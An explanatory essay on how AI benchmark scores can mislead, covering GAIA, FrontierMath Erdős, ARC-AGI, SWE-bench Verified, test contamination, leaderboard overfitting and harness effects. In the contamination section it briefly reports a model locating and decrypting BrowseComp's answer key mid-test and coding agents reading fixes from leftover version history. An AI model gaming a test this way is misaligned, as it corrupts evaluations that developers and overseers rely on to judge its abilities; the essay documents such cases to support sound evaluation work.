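*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 466 questions designed to be simple for people. Answering them requires looking things up, reading files or images and combining the results. One question asks how many people a certain clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to a US government website. Each question has one short answer, so grading is automatic. Human respondents got 92% right, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools got 15%. Mialon and colleagues argued that AGI depends on matching the average person's reliability at such questions, and called solving the set a milestone.

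All of GAIA's questions are public, but the answers to 300 of them are withheld for a public leaderboard. Researchers who want to grade runs themselves use the other questions, whose answers are on the web. On 165 of these, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, by Claude Opus 4. That was well below the human figure, but the result is old by 2026 standards. OpenAI did not include GAIA in its results for Astra, but reported a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, another test of web research.

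A high score on GAIA would support the claim that a system can complete a chain of ordinary steps with common tools. It would not show whether the system can manage work that lasts for weeks or notice that someone has asked the wrong question.

### Unsolved research problems

In a May 2026 newsletter summarized in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that a reasoning test can no longer be at once text-only, quick to take, easy to grade and something that human experts do better than AI. Designers who use unsolved problems give up the last of these.

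*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026, so there was no complete solution for a model to have memorized. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

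Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, Astra solved five. In the same week, OpenAI published its score of 97.6% on Tier 4. Some of the gap may be due to the format rather than the difference between known and unknown mathematics. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

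Unsolved mathematics problems have no human pass mark, because everyone who has tried them has failed. A success on one is stronger evidence than a failure, whereas on the ARC tests a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Settling a famous conjecture is strong evidence of research ability in that part of mathematics, but failing to settle it shows only that the system is no better than the mathematicians who tried.

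The score also depends on who chooses the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were open, and he calls the choice very personal. Seven concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of his, so one new idea could conceivably settle several at once. He had previously criticized the use of the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. The selection also partly screened out problems that models could solve, since people had been trying AI systems on Erdős's problems since 2025 and any they solved were no longer open, so a first score near zero was to be expected.

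The set is already becoming less useful as a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Later models may have learned these solutions in training. Epoch can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, but the remaining set will be smaller and probably harder.

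Its other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires solvers to find objects that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Some of these objects may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could confirm, so even a perfect system would fall short of 100%. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this set and retires each problem once someone solves it.

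First Proof, a project by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so an answer exists but is not on the web. In October 2026, thirty experts graded proofs of ten such problems by hand. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra solved seven, at a total cost of $36, and that ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The experts also judged credit to earlier work and exposition, which automatic graders do not assess. Only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

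## Contamination: when test items reach the model

The first premise is that the model has not seen the test items. Contamination can make this false even when nobody cheats, because a developer that trains on a large part of the web will include some test questions by accident and may never find out.

A leak is most likely to change whether a system passes when its true score is just below the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 85% and the system gets every leaked item right. If it would score 70% without the leak, half the test has to leak before it passes. If it would score 84%, about 6% is enough, or eight tasks in a set of 120.

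### Four routes

Test items can get into the training data without their answers. This is less harmful than a leaked answer key, but a company that has the items can take its time working out the answers. ARC grid puzzles make this easy, because anyone can check a proposed rule against the example pairs.

A model can also learn the answer to a test item without seeing the item. In one software test, the system has to add a feature to Django, a popular web framework, and the hidden checks require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 nevertheless mentioned `edit_only` and correctly placed it at around version 4.1 of Django. The release notes for that version describe the setting, so a model could have learned it without any leak of the test.

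A third route is through testing itself, when a tester sends items over the internet to a company's model. If the company stores the items, they may end up in the training data of its next model. This doesn't affect the score from the first test, but it can make the next model's score unreliable.

Finally, an agent may look up the answers during the test. In 2025 Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that search agents had retrieved copies of the test data, with answers, for about 3% of the questions in three well-known benchmarks. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web-research test BrowseComp, had twice worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Cutting off the web does not always prevent this. In 2025 researchers found that some coding agents had read the correct fix in the project's version history, which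 the testers had left on the machine.

ARC Prize turns off tools by default when it tests commercial models. It rules out web search in particular because a search query could also expose a hidden task online. Entries in its Kaggle contest run offline.

### Ways to detect it

The oldest method is to search for overlapping text. The developer cuts each test item into short runs of words (OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 in 2020), searches the training data for each run, and compares the model's scores on matched and unmatched items. Only someone with the training data can do this, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions and got scores close to GPT-4's, although the standard overlap check found no overlap. Grid puzzles are even easier to disguise, since a rotated and recoloured copy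 may not share any row with the original.

A canary string is a long random code that test designers put in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find and delete documents containing it before training. After training, a tester can ask the model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. But that document might be a web page about canary strings, and a model that fails may still have seen the questions in a forum post that left the code out. Canary strings work well against accidental contamination if developers filter strictly, but they hardly help when other people repost questions without the code.

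A model's output sometimes shows what was in its training data. ARC Prize sends grids to models as rows of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the colours ARC's own display uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. That is convincing, but the 1,000 public training tasks and the many programs written for them would be enough to explain why the model knew the colours, so this is not evidence that a hidden task leaked.

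If the items have dates, a tester can compare scores on items from before and after the end of a model's training data. Shortly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that it solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A drop that large is hard to explain without memorization. Smaller drops are ambiguous because the newer problems may be harder, and companies often keep training a model on newer text after the date they announce.

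Testers can also change the names and numbers in an item so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. *Putnam-AXIOM*, a 2025 benchmark built from a university mathematics competition, includes 100 problems in both original and altered versions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. Altering a problem can accidentally make it harder, for instance by replacing a number that cancels neatly with one that doesn't. The method also doesn't detect a model that has memorized how to solve a problem, since the same steps still work with new numbers.

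### Building a twin of the test

The most direct check is to build a second test as similar as possible to the first, keep it secret, and see whether models do worse on it. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published with solutions in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they hired people to write 1,205 new problems without help from AI, and called the set GSM1k. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems.

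To check that the new problems matched the old ones, Zhang and colleagues showed four old problems and one new one to people who had not written any of them, and asked which was new. They were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Zhang and colleagues then ran dozens of models on both sets. The worst-affected models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in an early version of the paper). The drops were consistent across several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

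With this many problems, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points for a model scoring 80%, so a drop of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Memorization seems to account for only part of it. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to have bigger drops, but the relationship was moderate. A developer could get the same pattern without any leak by training on similar exercises or by choosing whichever version of a model did best on GSM8k. A twin test measures the combined effect of leaks and special preparation and can't separate the two.

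Some of the models with the largest drops still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can't do the mathematics.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam, compared models' performance on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified with their performance on loosely matched reports from projects outside the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which a system has to fix real faults in open-source software. In the study, models saw only the text of each report, not the code, and had to name the file that contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on the benchmark's reports and 53% on the others.

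The 23-point gap suggests memorization, because a model without the code has little other information to use. But the researchers could not match the two groups as closely as Zhang and colleagues had. The projects in SWE-bench are very popular, so a model could have learned their file names from tutorials and discussions without seeing the fix. The 53% on other projects also shows that a model can often make a good guess from the bug report alone.

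Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, is an even rougher counterpart to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, but on Witness it scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained for ARC-AGI-3's format, though not necessarily on its games. Since nobody matched the two sets of games, the difference in Opus 5's standing could also come from the games themselves.

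### The downgrading of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The benchmark soon became a standard part of model announcements.

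In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. It cited contamination and the many hidden tests that reject correct solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to get the other model to recite it. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the fix, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

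All three models recited details of at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description and the changed lines from a task's ID alone.

OpenAI also presents an answer by GPT-5.2 as the exact official fix, but the model reproduced the two added lines correctly and put them a few lines too early. There, they would reject anyone logging in to a site that identifies users by something other than a username, such as an email address. The example still shows that the model had been exposed to the fix, and also that a fix reproduced from memory doesn't always work.

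These recitations prove that parts of the benchmark were in the training data. They are a poor guide to how much this raised scores, partly because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could recite. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. If memory explains all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score.

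The faulty tests turned out to be at least as large a problem. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
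- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. The two problems also make each other worse, because when an unfair test rejects a sound solution, a model that remembers the official fix has an advantage over one that is better at programming. OpenAI's conclusion that further gains mostly reflect exposure to the benchmark goes somewhat beyond its evidence, but scores were already so near the 84% ceiling that the benchmark would soon have stopped separating good models.

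OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The company's probing had found contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix. The recommendation did not last, as OpenAI estimated in a later audit that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Why a semi-private set wears out

SWE-bench Verified was public from the start. ARC Prize's semi-private sets are much better protected, but every test of a commercial model sends the hidden items to another company. The foundation also often tests one model at several reasoning settings. If each run had a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% after 50 runs and 63% after 100. The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be far lower, but the total risk grows with each run. A leak is also permanent, because nobody can undo its effect on the company's later models.

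The foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, acknowledges that "limited leakage over time" is possible and describes two main defences. Companies must agree not to store the test items or the model's answers after processing them, a condition known as zero data retention. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that the important comparisons use fresh items. It also turns down many requests for testing to limit leakage.

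The foundation compares scores on public and semi-private items to detect contamination. Developers can train on the public items, so the foundation expects overfitting to show up there first. If the gap between the two scores then narrows over the years, the semi-private items may have leaked as well.

Comparing public and semi-private scores works best for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, so a clean system should show a gap. On ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are equally difficult, so neither a clean system nor one that has seen both sets would show a gap. The gap also disappears when a system solves nearly every task. For ARC-AGI-3, the normal gap is unclear because the foundation's policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while its technical paper describes the hidden games as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did score lower on the semi-private games.

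The foundation also uses the comparison to decide whether to accept scores from outside teams. The two scores must be within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Three points is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks are like random samples, a system that solves half of them would get scores more than 3 points apart by chance nearly two times in three. Chance differences of this size would hide a small leak.

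The fully private set provides a better check because no AI company had ever received its tasks. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Yi-Chia Chen's contest system did about as well on the private ones. If a system can score that high without a leak, a leak isn't necessary to explain the scores of commercial models, which have far more computing power.

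### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a new safety measure at Anthropic conflicted with the foundation's rule on data retention. From 9 June, Anthropic stored everything customers sent to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days. The measure covered what the company calls Mythos-class models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.

In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each could look harmless by itself. According to the page, staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see it only in specific circumstances, such as an automated warning, and a log they can't alter records every access. The system deletes the text after 30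 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. A forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes Anthropic's promise not to train new Claude models on the stored text.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under these terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The rule was hard to avoid because Anthropic did not offer zero retention in any workspace with access to the affected models. Older Claude models kept their previous terms.

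The foundation was arguably right to be strict, even though it relies on trust either way, since outsiders can't verify that a company deletes data immediately any more than they can verify a promise not to train on it. Stored items can also leak through a security breach or a mistake, and the risk grows the longer they are kept. The foundation had far more to lose than one result, because a leak would have reduced the value of the semi-private set for every later model from every company, and an exception for Anthropic would have been hard to refuse to others.

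Many businesses objected to the rule too, especially in regulated industries such as finance and health care. On 2 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced that eligible customers could use it with zero retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the longer-term plan to keep the records needed for safety monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls. That would suit a test designer, since the hidden items would never leave its own account. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose in August, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

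The change removed the general obstacle but did not guarantee that ARC Prize could test the model. Thirty days is still the default, and Anthropic individually notifies organisations that qualify for the exception. Meanwhile, the foundation had tested Opus 5 in July, including on semi-private items.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping test items secret protects a test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and answers were public, whereas most of the errors in FrontierMath's secret problems remained for more than a year and a half. A designer might also unintentionally favour puzzles that suit people who play a lot of video games, and readers of the results would have no way to notice the bias.

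Faulty items are a smaller problem for ARC than for expert question sets. Ordinary people solved every ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 item in testing, so few can be impossible or have a wrong answer on record. Some questions about selection remain, though, because ARC Prize designs the items, runs the tests and interprets the results, and some of its funding comes from the companies whose models it tests. Its policy bars sponsors from accessing hidden items or influencing testing, and bars staff and board members from decisions about a company in which they have an interest.

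*Announcing ARC Prize Verified* presents a hidden test set and a published, externally reviewed method as the foundation's answer to the problem. A panel of three outside academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the foundation's general methods but doesn't check individual results. A stronger version of this review would give independent reviewers a random sample of the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish an estimate of the error rate.

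Others have proposed ways to reduce the need for secrecy. In 2023 Alon Jacovi and colleagues recommended publishing test data only in encrypted form, and refusing to test commercial models unless the company guarantees that it won't train on the items. Encryption keeps automatic web crawlers from collecting the data by accident, though the BrowseComp case shows that a capable agent can decrypt it if the key is also public. In 2024 Tanmay Rajore and colleagues proposed using cryptography or sealed hardware to run a model on test items that its owner never sees. This would protect both the test and the model, and would remove much of the need for trust in the Fable 5 dispute. It is harder to set up than ordinary testing over the internet, especially for very large models.

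The simplest proposal is to publish the items once a test has served its purpose. Zhang and colleagues planned to do this with GSM1k, which they withheld at first to keep it useful. Designers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items at the start, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an item. Outsiders could then confirm that the published items were the ones used in the test, and check them for errors and bias. But they could do this only after companies had announced their scores, and by then companies would usually be testing their best models on a newer benchmark.

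## Overfitting to a test whose items stay secret

A score can mislead even if no hidden item leaks. The second premise is that nobody specially prepared the system for this kind of item, and developers can violate it in two ways. They can try many versions of a system and report the one that scored best, which inflates the score through luck. They can also train a system on huge numbers of puzzles that resemble the hidden ones, which gives it a real skill, though perhaps one that is useful only on the test.

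### The best of many tries

Suppose 100 teams enter a contest with 120 hidden tasks, and every team's system would solve 85% of an endless supply of such tasks. Their scores still differ, because each system happens to suit some of the 120 tasks better than others. The standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.033, or about 3.3 points.

If the scores are independent, the highest of the 100 will on average be about 8 points too high:

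| Number of systems, all truly at 85% | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

Tested on 120 new tasks, the winner would probably fall back to around 85%.

Real contests have far more entries than this. The 2025 ARC Prize drew 15,154, and Faisal reports 98,208 from 8,466 teams across the two 2026 contests. The inflation is still usually smaller than in the table, partly because many teams use the same open models and so tend to fail the same tasks. If the luck of any two systems has a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected bonus halves, to about 4 points. Systems also differ in ability, so the winner is usually strong as well as lucky. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, luck would account for only two or three points of the winner's score.

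People can also select the best result one item at a time. Zeng and colleagues reported 98.98% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games using a rule they disclosed. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. If two independent runs each had a 70% chance of finishing a game, keeping the better one would raise the chance to 91%. The rule also requires each game's score, which contestants don't get for hidden games.

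### Remedies for repeated testing

The usual remedy is to score the final entries on a separate set for which nobody has yet received scores, as the ARC-AGI-2 contests do. Nguyen and Trinh record that the 2025 winner, NVARC, had reported 27.64% on hidden tasks, presumably the semi-private ones used for the running leaderboard. Its official score on the private set was 24.03%. Selection would produce a drop, but chance alone often produces a difference of 3.6 points between two sets of 120 tasks.

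A secret final test set stops teams from tuning their entries to it, but luck can still help decide the winner because many teams compete on that set. A single system with a true score of 85% would reach Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% about 2% of the time. The best of ten such systems would reach it about 20% of the time if their scores were independent. Chen's lead over the pass mark is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it seems when considered alone.

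To remove this effect too, a team has to commit to one method before seeing any test score. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (2026) ran many methods on the data from old contests in predicting values across a map. In one contest, three of the methods had a lower error than the best published entry. But submitting only the method that looked best on the training data would have lost that contest and won on just one leaderboard in the collection.

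Organisers can also limit how much each score reveals. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues put a program between the researcher and the hidden data. For each question, the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the hidden data. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added and deducts from a budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser needs new data. Dwork and colleagues tested the program on pure noise, where no method's true accuracy can exceed 50%. Ordinary reuse of the hidden data gave an apparent accuracy of about 63%, while their program reported about 50%.

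Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule for contests in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard updates a team's score only if the new score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so the team learns nothing from small lucky gains. Hardt showed the need for such a rule using a contest about hospital stays. He could have climbed from around 150th place to 6th on the running leaderboard, without reading the patients' data, by submitting about 700 random variations and combining the ones that scored well.

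That attack wouldn't work on ARC puzzles, because a random grid is almost never right. Trying small changes to a working system does work, and the Ladder would help against that. But with 120 tasks, a margin of one standard error is about four tasks, so the leaderboard would hide most real improvements as well as the lucky ones.

### How large the effect has been

In image recognition, researchers looked for overfitting from repeated testing and found little. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedure to collect new test photos for a benchmark that the field had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photos, but their ranking stayed nearly the same, and the models with the best old scores lost the least. If repeated testing had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost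 the most, because their developers had the most past scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably a little harder. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the scores shown during 120 Kaggle contests with the final scores and also found little overfitting.

These results are less reassuring for ARC than they seem, because the original ImageNet test had 50,000 photos, which made the random error in a score about 20 times smaller than on 120 tasks. The best of 1,000 equally good models would have gained less than one percentage point by chance.

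More recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies got different scores, so a company could raise its published score just by entering the same model repeatedly and keeping the best result. The site's operators replied that the advantage was small and that new votes after a model's release would correct it.

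Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of the site's own data. With the largest amount, its win rate on a related test of chat answers rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a test of general knowledge didn't improve. The gain in win rate is much larger than luck usually produces, and a developer could achieve it without seeing any test items in advance.

### Training on generated lookalikes

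*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do the same with grid puzzles:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have a model attempt them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check each answer automatically and discard the wrong ones.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers.
5. Start again with the improved model, which can solve harder puzzles.

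The third step needs no human checking if the inventor writes each puzzle's rule as a short program, because running the program gives the correct output. The loop can therefore produce millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle may then be strictly new but so similar to several practice puzzles that the model hardly has to work anything out.

Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent overfitting, because a developer needs only the public tasks and the assumption that the hidden ones are similar. That assumption is reasonable for ARC-AGI-2, because the foundation built the public training tasks to introduce all the basic notions used in the hidden tasks. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that the training set contains every concept needed for the public evaluation set. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the tasks also share a format. Each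 has one correct answer, and the solver has to find the simplest rule that fits, so a system can exploit this common structure without having to explore.

### What the colour names show

Chollet and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way. Their main published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, unprompted, used ARC's colour names, green for 3 and magenta for 6. A random guess from ten colour names would get both right one time in 90, so coincidence is unlikely. The model wasn't applying another familiar code either, since 2 is green and 5 is magenta in the standard colours of a computer terminal.

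The colour names therefore show that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material. It could have learned them from public ARC material on the web, so they don't show that Google ran the loop above or that anyone at Google was trying to raise an ARC score. They also don't show how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues write that the overfitting may be accidental or intentional and that they can't measure its effect.

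Experiments on small models give some idea of the size. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained the same network twice and tested it on ARC-AGI-2. One version practised on generated variants of the older ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the other on variants of the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks:

| Practice puzzles | Right within 2 attempts | Right within 1,000 attempts |
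|---|---|---|
| Variants of ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 28.5% | 46.4% |
| Variants of ARC-AGI-2 tasks | 36.0% | 46.0% |

Better-matched practice added 7.5 points under the normal two-attempt rule, although the second version had far fewer variants of each task. With 1,000 attempts, the advantage disappeared. The matched practice seems to have made the network more likely to pick the right answer early, without increasing the number of puzzles it could solve given enough attempts.

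Results from the 2025 contest year are consistent with this but harder to interpret. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving, solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 8%. NVARC trained on 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them artificial, and scored 24%. But NVARC's model is also more than 500 times the size of the Tiny Recursive Model, so its higher score can't be attributed to the training data alone.

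Faisal reports that by the end of 2026 a model of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the contest's running leaderboard. A model that small, with no general training, can presumably do little except solve grid puzzles. Its score is the clearest sign that a narrow system can solve more than a third of the hidden tasks, though this is still far below the pass mark of 85%.

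### How one top contest system was built

The systems near the top in 2026 were not narrow in that sense, because they began with general-purpose language models. Frieder's system, which did well on the running leaderboards of both contests, is an example. Some of its parts would be just as useful elsewhere:

| Part | How specific to the contest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model | General |
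| Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents | General |
| Shrinking the model and managing its memory | Fitted to the contest's hardware, not to the puzzles |
| The procedures for solving grids and exploring games | Written for each of the two tests |
| Extra training on recorded attempts | Probably specific to the puzzles |

The extra training resembles the loop described above. A recorder saved exactly what the model wrote during its attempts and how probable each choice had been. Frieder then trained the model on this record, rewarding the choices that led to success. He used the resulting version in one of his selected entries for each contest, from the start for the grid puzzles and after six of the nine hours for the games.

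Frieder did not train the model on the hidden games, even during the test, and gave it no learned strategy for exploring. Anything the model discovered about a game had to fit into its notes and context. Its result is therefore better evidence of learning on the spot than a score that depends on thousands of practice games.

The general parts of the system may also be less general than they look. Alibaba could have trained its Qwen models on ARC-like puzzles, by accident or on purpose, and a contestant who downloads the finished model cannot tell whether it did. The Decoder notes the same uncertainty about Poetiq, which never trained its own system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks but relied on commercial models that might have been trained on them.

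### Whether practice disqualifies a score

People also practise, and a pianist's skill is real even though it took many hours to acquire. Practice counts as overfitting only if the skill doesn't help on other tasks. A system that has worked through millions of varied puzzles and then solves new ones written by strangers has learned something real. Arguably, general ability consists of broad practice. Children spend years handling objects, counting and playing games before anyone tests them, and a developer who prepares a model for a million kinds of problem may be giving it equivalent practice.

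One weakness of this argument is that the people in ARC's studies had not practised on the puzzles. At 2.7 minutes per puzzle, a person would need about 590 eight-hour days to work through NVARC's 104,539 puzzles. The generated puzzles are also practice for a particular test, unlike childhood experience, which prepares people for life in general. Psychologists treat that difference as important. People's scores go up when they retake intelligence tests, but a 2007 analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that the gains were largest on the parts that depend least on general ability. An examiner would trust a candidate's score less after learning that the candidate had spent months practising lookalike questions, even though this was not cheating.

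Chollet objects that if a developer has to generate puzzles, build a checker and pay for training for each new kind of task, much of the intelligence belongs to the developer. *ARC-AGI-3* extends this to AI reasoning in general, arguing that current models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and answers can be checked exactly. Grid puzzles, programming and mathematics meet both conditions, but deciding whether to close a school or how to comfort a friend does not. A developer could not generate a million such problems with correct answers, however much they spent.

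When a critic said Poetiq's puzzle solver might not be useful for real work, the company replied that the solver is specialized but the system that produced it is designed for general use. If software can prepare itself for a new kind of task as well as its developers could, the preparation is part of the software's own ability. Chollet's formula would still count the practice against it, but it would no longer matter that people had once done this work. A single solver for a single test can't establish that the system has this ability. Poetiq would have to show the system producing solvers for many unrelated tasks without help.

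Both sides can accept that a practised system is good at grid puzzles, but they disagree about how well it will do on other tasks. Neither its score nor its training history can settle that factual question. Light practice evidently doesn't guarantee broad skill either. In Vakde's project, which deliberately leaves out large synthetic data sets, a small network trained for an hour and a half on public puzzles scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

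### Making the secret items unlike the public ones

Changing the test can show whether practice has produced a broader skill. Vahdati and colleagues found seven systems with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. All seven did worse on the newer test, with relative drops of 23% to 77%. People did worse as well. Their average accuracy was 76% on the first test and 60% on the second, a relative drop of 21%. The system that lost 23% therefore adjusted to the harder puzzles about as well as people did, and only the much larger drops suggest overfitting to the old ones.

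*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers should make hidden items different in kind from anything they publish, as the foundation did with most of the hidden games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system with tools written specially for the games. It calls the private set "the decisive test" of whether those tools were merely fitted to the public games.

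At first, the remedy seemed to work. The best score on the semi-private games was about 0.5% in March 2026 and still only 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Then, with the foundation's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by the time the contest results came out in December. Models took longer to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2, although its hidden tasks closely resemble its public ones.

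A model can't have reached 81% by practising on copies of the 25 public games, because the hidden games work differently. But a developer who knows the format can commission thousands of small puzzle games with unstated rules and have a computer check whether the player has won. If the collection is varied enough, some of its games will resemble the hidden ones by chance. No AI company has published enough about its training to show whether this happened. The rise in scores could equally come from better general ability to explore and plan, since models improved at many kinds of long task over the same months.

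A cleaner test would use a format that appears after a model's training is complete. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, too late for Astra and Fable 5.2 to have been trained on its format. A high score would therefore be hard to attribute to practice, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening would produce low first scores whether or not the models were overfitted to the previous test. To separate the effects of screening and overfitting, the foundation would have to include some tasks in the new format that it chose before seeing how the models did on them.

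## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four published scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's minimal harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with two memory settings turned on | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents | 62.3% |
| Schema, a harness by outside researchers | 96.7% |

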